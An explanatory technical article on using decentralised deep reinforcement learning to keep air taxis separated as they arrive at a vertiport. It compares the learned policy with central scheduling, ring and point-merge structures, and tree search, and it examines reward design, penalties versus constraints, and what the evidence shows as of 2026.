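# Decentralised deep reinforcement learning for separating arriving air taxis, and how its safety could be assured

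## What has to be solved when air taxis arrive at a vertiport?

An air taxi is a small aircraft that carries passengers on short trips in and around a city. Most designs are electric vertical take-off and landing (eVTOL) aircraft. They fly between vertiports, where they land, load, charge and take off again. Aircraft can approach a vertiport from any direction, but it has few landing pads, so they converge in the surrounding terminal airspace, where they wait and make their approach. They must stay apart there and land in some order.

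At large airports, human controllers do this work by radio. Researchers have proposed having the aircraft do it themselves. Each aircraft would carry the same neural network, which would choose a manoeuvre based on that aircraft's own observations, and no central controller would issue commands. The network learns by trial and error in simulation, a method called deep reinforcement learning. Waltz, Okhrin and Schultz (2024) applied this idea to vertiport arrivals in *Self-organized free-flight arrival for urban air mobility*, and their version of the task is a convenient starting point.

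### The arrival task

Waltz and colleagues place the vertiport at the centre of a circular airspace with a radius of 800 m. The landing zone in the middle has a radius of 200 m. Aircraft enter the circle through gates in the north, east, south and west, and may then fly anywhere inside. All arrivals fly at one altitude and departures at another, and the circle contains no obstacles. Only one aircraft at a time may enter the landing zone, and each landing blocks it for 60 seconds. The others must stay inside the circle and clear of each other until their turn.

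The 60 seconds limit the vertiport to 60 landings an hour, however well the aircraft fly. If one aircraft arrives every 30 seconds, the queue grows by one aircraft a minute. If ten arrive together, the last waits at least nine minutes before starting its landing, using battery power throughout.

Hovering in a queue would be the simplest way to wait, but it takes much more power than cruising. A hovering aircraft supports its whole weight by pushing air downwards with its rotors, whereas in forward flight a wing provides most of the lift. In the ideal case, hovering takes a power of W × √(W / 2ρA), where W is the weight, ρ the density of the air and A the area that the rotors sweep. Level flight on the wing takes W × V / (L/D), where V is the speed and L/D the ratio of lift to drag. For example, an invented aircraft of 2,000 kg with 20 m² of rotor area, a cruising speed of 50 m/s and a lift-to-drag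 ratio of 10 needs about 390 kW to hover and about 100 kW to cruise, before losses. The ratio of hovering power to cruising power varies a good deal between designs.

Waltz and colleagues therefore rule out hovering. Their aircraft may fly at different speeds, but each is normally controlled only by turning, not by changing speed or altitude. They call these assumptions restrictive and point out that they make the problem harder, because all the aircraft have to keep moving around one another. Conventional air traffic uses two similar arrangements. In a holding pattern, aircraft fly loops until a controller releases them. In a point merge, they fly along an arc at a roughly constant distance from a common point, and the controller turns each one towards that point when a gap opens. The circular airspace combines the two but has no controller.

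In aviation, a loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the required minimum distance, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when they come within a smaller, more dangerous distance. Waltz and colleagues instead define an "incident" as a distance below 100 m and an "accident" as one below 10 m. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 13 m/s, a speed used in one of their tests, would close a 100 m gap in under four seconds. That speed is slow for an air taxi because the simulated vehicle is a small camera drone, the DJI Mavic Pro.

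There is no settled standard for how far apart air taxis should be kept. Vinogradov, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor Design and Separation Definition in Advanced Air Mobility*, screened 2,039 papers published up to June 2024 and kept 62 on passenger and heavy-freight eVTOL aircraft in cities. Only about a quarter of the 62 dealt with separation distances, and research often borrowed the standards of commercial and general aviation. Those distances may be larger than air taxis need, which would limit traffic without improving safety. But a smaller distance needs its own justification, and a policy that keeps aircraft 100 m apart has only met a threshold chosen by researchers, not one set by a regulator.

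### Three layers of conflict management

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, divides the work of keeping aircraft apart into three layers, which differ mainly in their time horizons.

Strategic conflict management comes first, often before take-off, and when done well it prevents most conflicts. It involves designing routes, matching demand to capacity, and timing departures and arrivals. For air taxis, it might mean holding an aircraft on the ground because the destination has no free landing slot, or confining traffic to corridors, which are defined routes between two vertiports.

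Separation provision, or tactical separation, deals with the conflicts that remain. A controller, a pilot or an automatic system watches the traffic in flight and changes a heading, speed or altitude early enough to preserve the required minimum separation. Collision avoidance is used when that has failed and only seconds remain. On airliners, a device called TCAS does this by telling the pilots to climb or descend. Under ICAO's concept, designers cannot count collision avoidance towards the level of safety that separation provision has to reach.

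The learned arrival policy belongs to the tactical layer. Waltz and colleagues mostly leave the other two layers outside the policy. They expect a pre-arrival service to regulate the flow into the circle, and they mention altitude changes as an emergency measure that the policy does not control. Reinforcement learning can be used in the other layers too. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) describes uses in traffic flow management, separation and collision avoidance. Waltz and colleagues also discuss a strategic system by Huang and colleagues, which chooses between delaying a flight on the ground, adjusting its speed and cancelling it.

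### Who decides, when, and on what information

Designs within the tactical layer still differ widely. Waltz and colleagues sort them by three distinctions from earlier work by Yang and Wei.

In a centralised system, one controller processes all the available information and sends a command to every aircraft, while in a decentralised system each aircraft chooses its own action using local information. Central control can find the best solution for the traffic as a whole, but the computation grows quickly with the number of aircraft, and a controller failure affects all of them. Decentralised control has no single point of failure, but nobody works out the combined result of the separate choices. Central schedulers for vertiports exist and are a serious alternative to decentralised control.

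Control can also be planning or reactive. A planning method fixes a path before the aircraft flies it, while a reactive method decides repeatedly from the current positions of the traffic. Control can be cooperative as well, which means that aircraft exchange messages, for instance about where they intend to turn. Non-cooperative control means only that they don't exchange messages. Sharing intentions makes the problem easier, but radio links fail, so a system that depends on them needs some way to keep working without them.

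Waltz and colleagues chose decentralised, reactive and non-cooperative control. "Non-cooperative" here means that the aircraft do not exchange plans. They still need each other's positions, speeds and headings, and the study of position errors assumes that each aircraft determines its position by satellite and broadcasts it. A practical version may therefore still depend on working radios and trustworthy position reports.

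### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a way to find a rule for making a sequence of decisions when people can score the results but can't specify the right decision for every situation. The decision-maker is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. In the arrival task, the agent is the ownship, the aircraft making the decision. The environment includes the vertiport and every intruder, meaning any other aircraft the ownship must avoid.

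At each time step the environment is in some state s, here the positions, speeds and headings of all the aircraft. The agent takes an action a, such as a turn of a few degrees. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward r, a number that the designer's formula computes: negative for coming too close to an intruder, positive for progress towards the pad when it is the aircraft's turn to land. The standard model for this loop is the Markov decision process, which has five parts, (S, A, P, R, γ):

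- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action.
- R is the reward function.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

A policy, written π, is the rule that turns the agent's input into an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

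E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a penalty of 10 a minute ahead counts as about 5.5 now. The agent therefore has a reason to turn before a conflict becomes urgent, while later events count for less.

The E stands for an average, which matters for safety because rare events barely change it. A penalty of 10 with a probability of one in a million lowers the expected return by 0.00001. A small saving in time or gain in comfort can outweigh that, and the difference is unlikely to affect training. Even with a larger penalty, a high return is evidence about typical behaviour and does not limit the worst case.

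How does training find a good policy? One family of methods estimates the value of actions. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, which dates from the late 1980s, starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between a slightly better-informed estimate and the old one. In a small problem, the estimates can be stored in a table. Aircraft positions and headings vary continuously, so a table can't list every possible state, and deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to approximate the values instead.

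Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that raises the return. Actor-critic methods combine this with value estimation. One network, the actor, selects actions, and another, the critic, estimates their value. Those estimates are used to decide how to adjust the actor. This suits steering, where the action is continuous, such as an angle. Waltz and colleagues use an actor-critic method. The critic is needed only for training, so only the actor would run on the aircraft.

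So far the agent has had the true state as its input. Real aircraft have only measurements, which contain errors and arrive late, and no sensor measures what an intruder is about to do. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to the model a set O of possible observations and a function Z that gives the probability of each one. The policy then has to work from observations. A single observation may leave out something important (one position report does not reveal a turn), so many policies also take in a short history of earlier ones.

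### Many aircraft, one policy

When several aircraft learn at once, each becomes part of the others' environment. Razzaghi and colleagues explain that in the simplest approach, where every agent learns by itself, the environment appears to change as the other agents change their behaviour, so past experience becomes misleading. Learning a value for every combination of actions avoids this problem, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Twenty aircraft with five possible turns each have 5²⁰ joint actions, about 95 trillion.

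A common compromise is central training with decentralised execution. During training in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use information that no single aircraft would have in flight. In one well-known version, each agent's critic receives extra information about the other agents' policies. In operation, the aircraft use neither the critics nor the extra information, and each computes its action from its own observations.

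Waltz and colleagues place their method in this category because all the aircraft share one set of network parameters. The aircraft still act differently, since each feeds its own observations into the network. Sharing also removes the need to know the number of aircraft in advance, because each new arrival runs another copy of the same policy. However, if the network selects a bad turn in some unusual geometry, every aircraft that meets that geometry will make the same bad turn, and two aircraft in conflict may well both be in it. This shared weakness is easy to overlook when decentralised control is credited with avoiding a single point of failure.

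The formal model for a team of agents with separate observations is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For n aircraft it consists of:

- the agents, numbered 1 to n;
- the set S of states of the whole airspace;
- a set Aᵢ of actions for each agent i, so that one joint action is a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which depend on what all the agents do;
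- one reward R(s, a), common to the team;
- a set Oᵢ of observations for each agent, and the probability Z(o | s′, a) of the joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ);
- the discount factor γ.

Each agent has a policy πᵢ that maps the history of its own observations to an action. The task is to find the policies (π₁, …, πₙ) that maximise the expected discounted sum of R. If the agents share a policy, π₁ = π₂ = … = πₙ. Exact solutions can be computed only for small problems, even with two agents, so practical methods produce policies that perform well in simulation but may not be optimal.

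The arrival study fits the Dec-POMDP model only approximately. Waltz and colleagues write out the single-agent POMDP and reward each aircraft for its own situation, whereas a Dec-POMDP has one reward for the whole team. An aircraft that maximises its own return therefore gains no direct reward for making room for two others whose conflict does not involve it. A model with separate rewards is called a partially observable stochastic game. The fit is also approximate because the number of aircraft changes as some arrive and others land.

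### Air taxis in December 2026

Traffic dense enough to need any of this does not yet exist. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that no eVTOL aircraft had a type certificate, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of an aircraft design, on 1 December 2026. The operating rules are further along. The FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* page says the agency has finished updating its regulations for powered-lift aircraft, the category that covers these designs. Two leading American developers, Joby and Archer, now aim to carry their first commercial passengers in the United States in 2027. According to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026), this is because FAA pilots have yet to begin certification flights on Joby's aircraft, and Archer has yet to fly its own from hover to wing-borne flight with a pilot on board.

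An FAA pilot programme lets manufacturers fly real missions before certification. AIN reports flights in about a dozen states, with cargo that included a pig heart and disaster-response equipment. Few of these flights are relevant to autonomous arrivals. Three manufacturers are testing autonomous flight in the programme, but only Elroy Air is using an eVTOL aircraft, a hybrid-electric freighter. Joby and Reliable Robotics are using converted Cessna Caravans, which are conventional aeroplanes, with safety pilots on board. Outside that group, Wisk has opened a vertiport in Hollister to test its autonomous Generation 6 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *Wisk Aero Opens eVTOL Vertiport at Hollister Airport*).

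Dubai has certified two of four planned vertiports, but service still has to wait for Joby's aircraft and the remaining approvals (Browning, 2026, *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*). The city aims to start in the first half of 2027 with two aircraft on one route (Christou, 2026, *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch*), so there will not be much of a queue to land at first.

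China has gone furthest with pilotless passenger flight. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports that the manufacturer EHang has, by its own count, completed more than 5,000 such flights in Hefei with its EH216-S. The aircraft has a Chinese type certificate and the local operator has an operating certificate, but regulators have delayed approval for commercial passenger service there. EHang's chief executive attributed the delay to general caution after a serious accident in June involving a piloted light aircraft, according to *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026). The EH216-S follows preset routes under supervision from the ground, so these flights provide little evidence about whether aircraft can keep themselves separated on a crowded approach without a controller.

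The evidence on using decentralised deep reinforcement learning to separate arriving air taxis comes from simulation and tests with small drones. Waltz and colleagues simulated up to 30 arrivals in a run. Their physical test used five quadcopters of about 27 g each, flying at 0.15 m/s in a circle with a radius of 1.2 m.

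## How would a central schedule or fixed rules handle the same traffic?

Several methods could bring the same aircraft to the same pad without a learned policy. A central computer can give each aircraft a landing time, or the airspace can contain rings or arcs that put arrivals in order. Aircraft can also search for a good manoeuvre during flight.

### Scheduling every landing

*eVTOL Arrival Sequencing and Scheduling for On-Demand Urban Air Mobility* (Kleinbekman, Mitici and Wei, 2018) formulates the arrival problem as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers, here 0 or 1. A standard solver can find the solution that gives the lowest value and prove that no other solution gives a lower one.

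Their vertiport has one pad and two approach fixes, A and B, which are points 400 m from the pad that arrivals must cross. Scheduling starts 3,900 m out. From there an aircraft can land after anything from 307 to 667 seconds, if its battery allows, because it can absorb delay by descending more slowly. For each aircraft i, the program chooses:

- aᵢ and bᵢ, which show whether the aircraft uses fix A or fix B (one is 1, the other 0);
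- sᵢⱼ, for every other aircraft j, which is 1 if i lands before j and 0 if it lands after;
- Eᵢ and Lᵢ, the number of seconds by which i reaches its fix earlier or later than on its most energy-efficient path.

These choices determine the required time of arrival at the pad, RTAᵢ. The objective is to minimise the total cost of deviations:

minimise Σ [ cₑEᵢ + cₗ(Lᵢ + Dᵢ) ]

Dᵢ is the extra flying time if the aircraft has to use the slower fix. The weights are cₑ = 10 and cₗ = 30, so a second of lateness costs three times as much as a second of earliness. The separation constraint at the pad is:

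RTAᵢ ≥ RTAⱼ + 90 − M·sᵢⱼ

M is a very large number. If i lands after j, then sᵢⱼ = 0 and i must land at least 90 seconds later. If i lands first, M makes this inequality always true, and the matching inequality for j enforces the gap instead. Similar constraints separate aircraft that use the same fix, and another requires each aircraft to land before its battery limit.

The last three aircraft in the ten-aircraft test are few enough to schedule by hand. Aircraft 7 lands at 847 s, so the pad is next available at 937 s. The earliest possible landing times are 892 s for aircraft 8 (battery at 25%), 987 s for aircraft 9 (14%) and 1,072 s for aircraft 10 (28%).

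| Landing order | Landing times (s) | Delays in that order (s) | Total delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 | 937, 1,027, 1,117 | 45, 40, 45 | 130 |
| 9, 8, 10 | 987, 1,077, 1,167 | 0, 185, 95 | 280 |
| 9, 10, 8 | 987, 1,077, 1,167 | 0, 5, 275 | 280 |

The other three orders make aircraft 9 wait at least 175 seconds. First come, first served gives the smallest total delay but delays aircraft 9 by 40 seconds. The solver's solution uses the second order, and Kleinbekman and colleagues attribute this to aircraft 9's low charge. Protecting that one battery more than doubles the total delay compared with first come, first served. The third order has the same total as the second because the objective adds up seconds regardless of which aircraft waits. Only a battery limit rules out the third order, because aircraft 8, with a 25% charge, can absorb 269 seconds of delay, six fewer than that order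 requires.

Real traffic keeps arriving after the solver has finished. *A Rolling-horizon eVTOL Arrival Scheduling for On-demand Urban Air Mobility* (Kleinbekman, Mitici and Wei, 2019) handles this by planning two periods ahead, fixing the landing times in the first, then moving forward one period and solving again. No aircraft may move more than two places from its position in first-come, first-served order. This version has two pads and lets aircraft hover at the edge of the area when a slow descent can't absorb the delay.

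In a simulated day of Houston traffic, the average delay in the busiest hour was 50 seconds and the longest delay was 309 seconds. Throughout the day, the schedule gave shorter average and maximum delays than first come, first served. The results depend heavily on the assumed spacing, for which no air taxi standard exists. Increasing the spacing from 90 to 100 seconds raised peak delays by up to 75%, while a spacing of 60 seconds kept average delays to 10 seconds or less.

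Neither version replaces tactical separation, because the constraints keep aircraft apart at the fixes and the pad but not on the way to the fixes. Both versions also assume aircraft arrive on time, and the 2019 study leaves uncertain flight performance to future work.

### Rings and arcs

Structured airspace coordinates aircraft partly through fixed routes. Bertram and Wei's 2020 design, as Waltz and colleagues describe it, surrounds the vertiport with concentric rings, possibly at different altitudes. Aircraft move from the outer rings to the inner ones in fixed directions, and a guidance algorithm keeps them apart. They land in the order they entered. Waltz and colleagues borrowed the circular airspace and its four gates but removed the rings and the fixed directions.

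*Real-time Priority-aware UAS Arrival Planning Framework for Multi-layer UTM* (Mohapatra, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) combines rings with a central planner. The outer ring has eight waiting slots at an altitude of 200 m, and the inner ring has four at 100 m. The slots are fixed positions, so aircraft must hover while waiting in them, which Waltz and colleagues rule out. The planner minimises average delay, giving emergencies more weight. To save time, it plans for one aircraft at a time, in order of priority and then arrival, and treats all earlier plans as fixed. This "greedy" method avoids conflicts but may miss the best overall schedule.

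With 12 aircraft, no wind and equal priorities, the average time from arrival to touchdown was 189 seconds. Giving aircraft 9 an emergency weight of five cut its time from 232 to 142 seconds. Five other aircraft took a combined 223 seconds longer, and the unweighted average rose to about 200 seconds. (The paper's figure of 248 seconds counts the emergency aircraft five times.) In a wind of only 1 m/s, the same priority doubled aircraft 6's time from 202 to 405 seconds, including about five minutes of hovering. A planner that prioritises one aircraft may therefore need a limit on how long it can hold any other.

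The same study simulated random arrivals, with 300 one-hour runs for each traffic level. Delays varied most, and some became very long, when an aircraft arrived every 60 seconds on average. This is close to capacity, because each aircraft leaves the inner ring only when the one ahead has cleared the pad. In still air, landings are therefore about 56 seconds apart. A third ring lengthened the minimum journey but made extreme delays less common.

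A point merge needs less planning. Aircraft on the arc are all equally far from the merge point, so once two of them turn in, the gap between them is their speed multiplied by the time between their turns. At 13 m/s, turns 60 seconds apart leave a gap of 780 m. The drawback is a longer flight. *Testing Applicability of Point Merge Systems for Göteborg Landvetter Airport* (Hardell, Polishchuk and Smetanová, 2025) compared optimally scheduled point-merge arrivals with recorded flights. Fuel use fell by about 5% because the descents were more efficient, but time and distance in the terminal airspace rose by 10.4%. An air taxi arriving with little charge may not be able to fly for that much longer.

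Vertiports also have less room than airports. *Revisiting the Point Merge sequencing technique*, an early-stage paper from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, develops a version of point merge that fits a long delaying path into a smaller area. A 2026 capacity study by Chang and colleagues, which Mohapatra and colleagues cite, applies point merge to vertiport arrivals.

### Searching during the flight

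Yang and Wei (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Computational Guidance with Separation Assurance for Autonomous Urban Air Mobility*, use no trained network. Every five seconds, each aircraft can turn left at 5° per second, turn right at the same rate or fly straight. It chooses by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The next action to simulate is the one with the highest value of:

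r̄ⱼ + 2C√(2 ln n / nⱼ)

Here r̄ⱼ is the average reward from action j so far, n is the number of visits to the current state, and nⱼ is the number of times the search has tried j. The second term is larger for actions with few trials, and C sets its weight. The reward is zero for a loss of separation and otherwise rises as the aircraft nears its destination. In most cases the search runs 100 simulations, each three steps deep.

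The aircraft decide in sequence to avoid searching over all combinations of turns. The first searches for its own move, initially assuming that the others will fly straight, and radios its choice to them. The second takes that choice into account in its own search, and so on. If a message is lost, the aircraft that haven't yet decided have to plan without knowing about that turn.

Yang and Wei simulated flights between seven vertiports over New York, dividing the airspace into seven sectors to limit the messages and computation. They define a loss of separation as two aircraft coming within 0.5 nautical miles (926 m) of each other, and an NMAC as two coming within 500 feet (152 m). With sectors, there were about 0.0105 losses of separation per flight hour, or one in 95 hours, and 0.000145 NMACs per flight hour. The average and spread of the NMAC rate across the five runs match a single NMAC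 in roughly 6,900 flight hours, compared with two without sectors. These are too few events to show that sectors reduced NMACs.

In a stress test, 10 to 20 aircraft flew towards the opposite side of a circle. With the search, each had less than a 1% chance of losing separation, whereas over 90% lost it when no aircraft manoeuvred. But these tests cover only cruising flight, and Yang and Wei leave arrivals to other methods, so their results can't show how the search would handle a queue for one pad.

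### False arrival times

A scheduler that relies on reported arrival times gives operators a reason to misreport them. *Secure Coordination for Vertiport Sequencing in Advanced Air Mobility* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) models a coordinator that minimises the sum of squared differences between assigned and reported times while keeping a minimum gap.

Suppose two aircraft would arrive at 100 and 120 seconds, and landings must be 60 seconds apart. If both report truthfully, the coordinator assigns 80 and 140 seconds, which moves each by 20 seconds. If the second aircraft falsely reports 110 seconds, the coordinator assigns 75 and 135 seconds. The landing order stays the same, but the second aircraft is now only 15 seconds from its true time, while the first is 25 seconds from its own.

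Independent surveillance, such as radar, limits how far a reported arrival time can be from the truth without being detected. If it can estimate an arrival time only to within ε seconds, a false report within ε of the truth looks honest. Im and colleagues distinguish selfish operators from outside attackers. A selfish operator knows the coordinator's rule and picks the undetectable report that suits it best, so the coordinator should choose a rule that works well even when operators respond this way. An outside attacker picks the reports that do the most harm, so the coordinator should minimise the harm in the worst case. The May 2026 paper is an extended abstract with seven planned experiments and no results yet, so it is unknown how much delay this protection would add.

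Another approach is to remove the incentive to misreport. *Incentive-Compatible Vertiport Reservation in Advanced Air Mobility* (2024) proposes an incentive-compatible auction for landing reservations, meaning that no bidder can gain by misreporting what a slot is worth to it. Such an auction does not protect against an attacker who only wants to cause disruption. Removing the coordinator would not solve the problem either, because aircraft that sequence themselves still depend on each other's position reports.

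### Should there be a central controller?

Computing time is a common argument against central control. On an ordinary desktop computer, the 2018 program took 1.6 seconds for 10 aircraft, 79 seconds for 40 and 5,333 seconds, or about an hour and a half, for 80. The program has to decide the order of every pair of aircraft, which means 45 decisions for 10 aircraft and 3,160 for 80.

But one pad never has 80 aircraft on approach. At 90 seconds per landing, it handles at most 40 an hour, and each aircraft spends 307 to 667 seconds between the scheduling boundary and the pad. At full capacity, about three to seven aircraft are on approach at once, and the solver could schedule them in under two seconds. The two-pad version needed 5.7 seconds to plan with five-minute periods and 510 seconds with 20-minute periods, but there is little reason to plan that far ahead for on-demand traffic. So computing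 time is no longer a good reason to remove the controller at vertiports with one or two pads.

Computing time can still matter across a whole city. *Autonomous Decision Making for Air Taxi Networks* (2024) found that tree search greatly reduced losses of separation, but switched to a simpler greedy planner for 100 or more aircraft because its simulator was too slow. Faster approximations exist, such as the genetic algorithm that Ko and Ahn use in *On-Demand Urban Air Mobility Scheduling with Operational Considerations* to find near-optimal schedules. If the computation moves on board, limits on heat, power and size restrict it to processors much slower than desktop ones, as Bertram and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fast Markov Decision Process-Based Algorithm for Collision Avoidance in Urban Air Mobility*.

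The risk of a single point of failure is a better argument for local control. A failed central controller can't sequence new arrivals or replan after a gust or an emergency. Backup computers help, and aircraft that already have landing times can keep following them for a few minutes, but those aircraft need another way to stay apart once the plan becomes unworkable. The risk of losing communications also favours local control, though less clearly, because Yang and Wei's decentralised search depends on messages at every decision.

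Central control is better at choosing the landing order. Finding the best sequence, moving an aircraft with a nearly empty battery forward and limiting delays to the others requires information on every aircraft. Waltz and colleagues' rule of letting the closest aircraft land first can't do this unless aircraft also share their battery levels. A central schedule isn't automatically fair, as the table shows, but an operator can see who is waiting and change the weights. In *Centralized and Decentralized Approaches to Advanced Air Mobility Traffic Management*, Chin makes fairness between operators and flights a design goal alongside efficiency.

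A schedule is also easier to check. It is a short list of times, and a separate program can confirm every gap and battery limit before any aircraft receives it. When each aircraft chooses one turn at a time, the landing times become known only as they fly. These differences hold whether or not the controller uses learning. In *Graph Learning Based Decision Support for Multi-Aircraft Take-Off and Landing*, KrisshnaKumar, Witter and colleagues (2023) trained a central controller by reinforcement learning, and it outperformed a first-come, first-served rule in a simulation with four aircraft.

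The case for decentralised control is therefore much stronger for keeping aircraft apart than for deciding which one lands next. A central scheduler could set the landing order and times, while each aircraft handles separation and falls back on a simple landing rule if the scheduler fails.

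## How does a learned policy let each aircraft steer for itself?

Waltz and colleagues split the work similarly. A short hand-written rule picks the next aircraft to land, and a neural network chooses a turn for each aircraft every second. The network must learn to keep each aircraft inside the 800 m circle at a safe distance from the others, and to fly it to the 200 m landing zone when the rule allows.

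### The landing signal

Each aircraft has a landing signal, σ, which is 1 when it should enter the landing zone and −1 when it should stay out. Once the vertiport is free, a rule that is not learned sets σ to 1 for the aircraft closest to the zone. An operator could use a different rule, as Waltz and colleagues point out, and the network would still receive either 1 or −1.

They argue that the rule needs no central computer, because every aircraft observes the others' positions and can compare their distances to the vertiport. This works only if all the aircraft reach the same answer. Suppose two of them are 400 m and 405 m from the vertiport. If both use the same broadcast positions, they agree on which is closer, even if the positions are slightly wrong. If one has missed the latest broadcast, each may calculate that it is closer and turn in. The aircraft also need to know when the 60 seconds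 after the previous landing are over. The vertiport could solve both problems by broadcasting the signal, but that would bring back a small central component.

### From observations to a turn

Each aircraft flies at a constant speed and can only turn, so the network outputs a single number, a, between −1 and 1. Each second, the heading changes by a × 5°. At 13 m/s, the tightest turn has a radius of about 150 m, and a full circle takes 72 seconds.

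The network's input starts with three numbers about the ownship: the direction of the vertiport relative to its nose, the distance to the vertiport, and the landing signal. Six more numbers describe each of the other aircraft. Four are its distance, direction, difference in speed and difference in heading. The other two describe the closest point of approach, where the two aircraft would be nearest each other if both kept their present speed and heading: the distance between them at that point and the time until they reach it.

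If p is the intruder's position relative to the ownship and w its relative velocity, the time and distance are:

t = −(p · w) / |w|²

d = |p + t·w|

For example, the ownship might be flying north at 13 m/s while an intruder 400 m ahead and 50 m to the right flies south at the same speed. The relative position is (50, 400) and the relative velocity is (0, −26), so the aircraft will be closest at t = 400/26, which gives about 15 seconds' warning. Only the sideways offset will remain by then, so they will pass 50 m apart, half the study's 100 m threshold for an incident.

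Waltz and colleagues divide each number by a constant so that all the inputs have similar sizes. The intruder in the example would enter the network like this:

| Input | Actual value | Divided by | Network input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 403 m | 1,000 m | 0.40 |
| Direction from the ownship's nose | 7° right | 180° | 0.04 |
| Speed difference | 0 m/s | 6 m/s | 0 |
| Heading difference | −180° | 180° | −1 |
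| Distance at closest point of approach | 50 m | 100 m | 0.50 |
| Time to closest point of approach | 15.4 s | 60 s | 0.26 |

The last two inputs can be calculated from the others, but the study found that including them improved the results. They can be misleading when courses are nearly parallel, as Waltz and Okhrin (2022) describe for vessels in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*. Two aircraft flying side by side, 110 m apart at the same speed, are predicted never to get closer. If one turns 5° towards the other, which takes a second, they are then predicted to pass about 5 m apart in 97 seconds. Waltz and Okhrin therefore combined the prediction with the current distance in their measure of risk. The arrival policy receives the current distance as a separate input, which serves the same purpose. The predictions also assume straight flight, so they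 are less accurate when the aircraft circle while waiting.

The study calls the observations local, but they cover every other aircraft in the circle, up to 1,600 m away. Although each aircraft makes its own decisions, with 25 aircraft it needs an input of 3 + 24 × 6 = 147 numbers a second, much the same data that a central controller would need for the same airspace. The input omits wind, battery charge, time spent waiting, and the other aircraft's planned next moves.

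### Four rewards and their exchange rate

During training, each aircraft receives a reward with four parts for every second of flight. In the table, D is the distance in metres to the nearest other aircraft.

| Part | Reward for one second | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | −10 if D is 100 or less; otherwise −5 × exp(−(D − 100)² / 160.5²) | 3/7 |
| Landing | With the signal: metres of progress towards the vertiport, divided by 10. Without it: −5 within 200 m of the centre, otherwise 0 | 3/7 |
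| Boundary | −5 at 1,000 m or more from the centre, otherwise 0 | 2/7 |
| Comfort | −a⁴ | 2/7 |

The total is the weighted sum. Waltz and colleagues found the weights by grid search, training with many combinations and comparing the results.

The comfort term barely penalises gentle turns. Before weighting, the penalty is 1 for a full 5° turn but only about 0.06 for a 2.5° turn. The boundary term starts 200 m outside the circle, so an aircraft can leave its airspace for a while without a penalty.

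The separation term has two gaps. It counts only the nearest aircraft, so a second intruder at 120 m adds no penalty if the first is at 110 m. The penalty rate is also constant below 100 m, so a pass at 90 m is penalised as much per second as one at 5 m, although anything below 10 m counts as an accident in the study. A closer pass usually lasts longer and so incurs a larger total penalty, but the formula has no extra penalty for a collision.

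The separation and landing rewards have equal weights, so their unweighted values can be compared directly. An aircraft with the signal that flies straight to the vertiport at 13 m/s receives a reward of 1.3 a second. It also receives a penalty of about 1.1 a second if another aircraft is 300 m away, or about 3.4 at 200 m. The reward and penalty are equal at about 286 m. If the landing aircraft has to pass closer than that to another aircraft, its net reward is negative during those seconds, but it may still gain overall by landing sooner.

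The study takes its training settings from an earlier paper on ships, *2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways* (2023), which uses a discount factor of 0.99. An aircraft 600 m from the centre needs about 31 seconds to reach the landing zone, and the progress reward for that flight has a discounted value of about 35 at the start. Delaying the flight by 34 seconds reduces this value by 10, which is also the penalty for spending one second within 100 m of another aircraft. Ignoring the smaller penalties just outside 100 m, the constants in the reward function therefore make one second of lost separation equivalent to about half a minute of delay, although nobody chose this trade-off as a safety requirement.

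### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

With a larger penalty, the policy could still trade violations for other rewards, but at a different rate. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against using fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. A constraint states the level that a system must meet, for instance "no more than ε". A penalty only sets how much each unit of violation subtracts from the reward, and the resulting level depends on everything else in the formula. Someone can relax the requirement by lowering a weight, and the change will look like ordinary tuning.

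They also show that the right weight may not exist. Suppose the task is to make cos x as small as possible for x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x = 30°. The penalty version minimises cos x + c·sin x instead. For any weight c below 1, the minimum is at 90°, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0°, which meets the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x, so no weight leads to 30°. With simpler, convex functions a correct weight exists, but training a neural network is rarely a convex problem.

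The alternative is to train with the constraint itself. One method adjusts the weight during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − ε))

Here g is the measured violation, ε the permitted level and η the size of the adjustment. The weight λ rises while g is above ε and falls while g is below it. For arrivals, g could be the share of flight time that an aircraft spends within 100 m of another. The designer would then set an acceptable share instead of guessing a penalty that might produce it.

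Even a constraint would not guarantee safety. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data. In the arrival example, the limit would also apply to an average, which can hide rare collisions just as the expected return can. The case for constraints is that they make the requirement visible and checkable, though it still has to be checked.

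### A network for any number of aircraft

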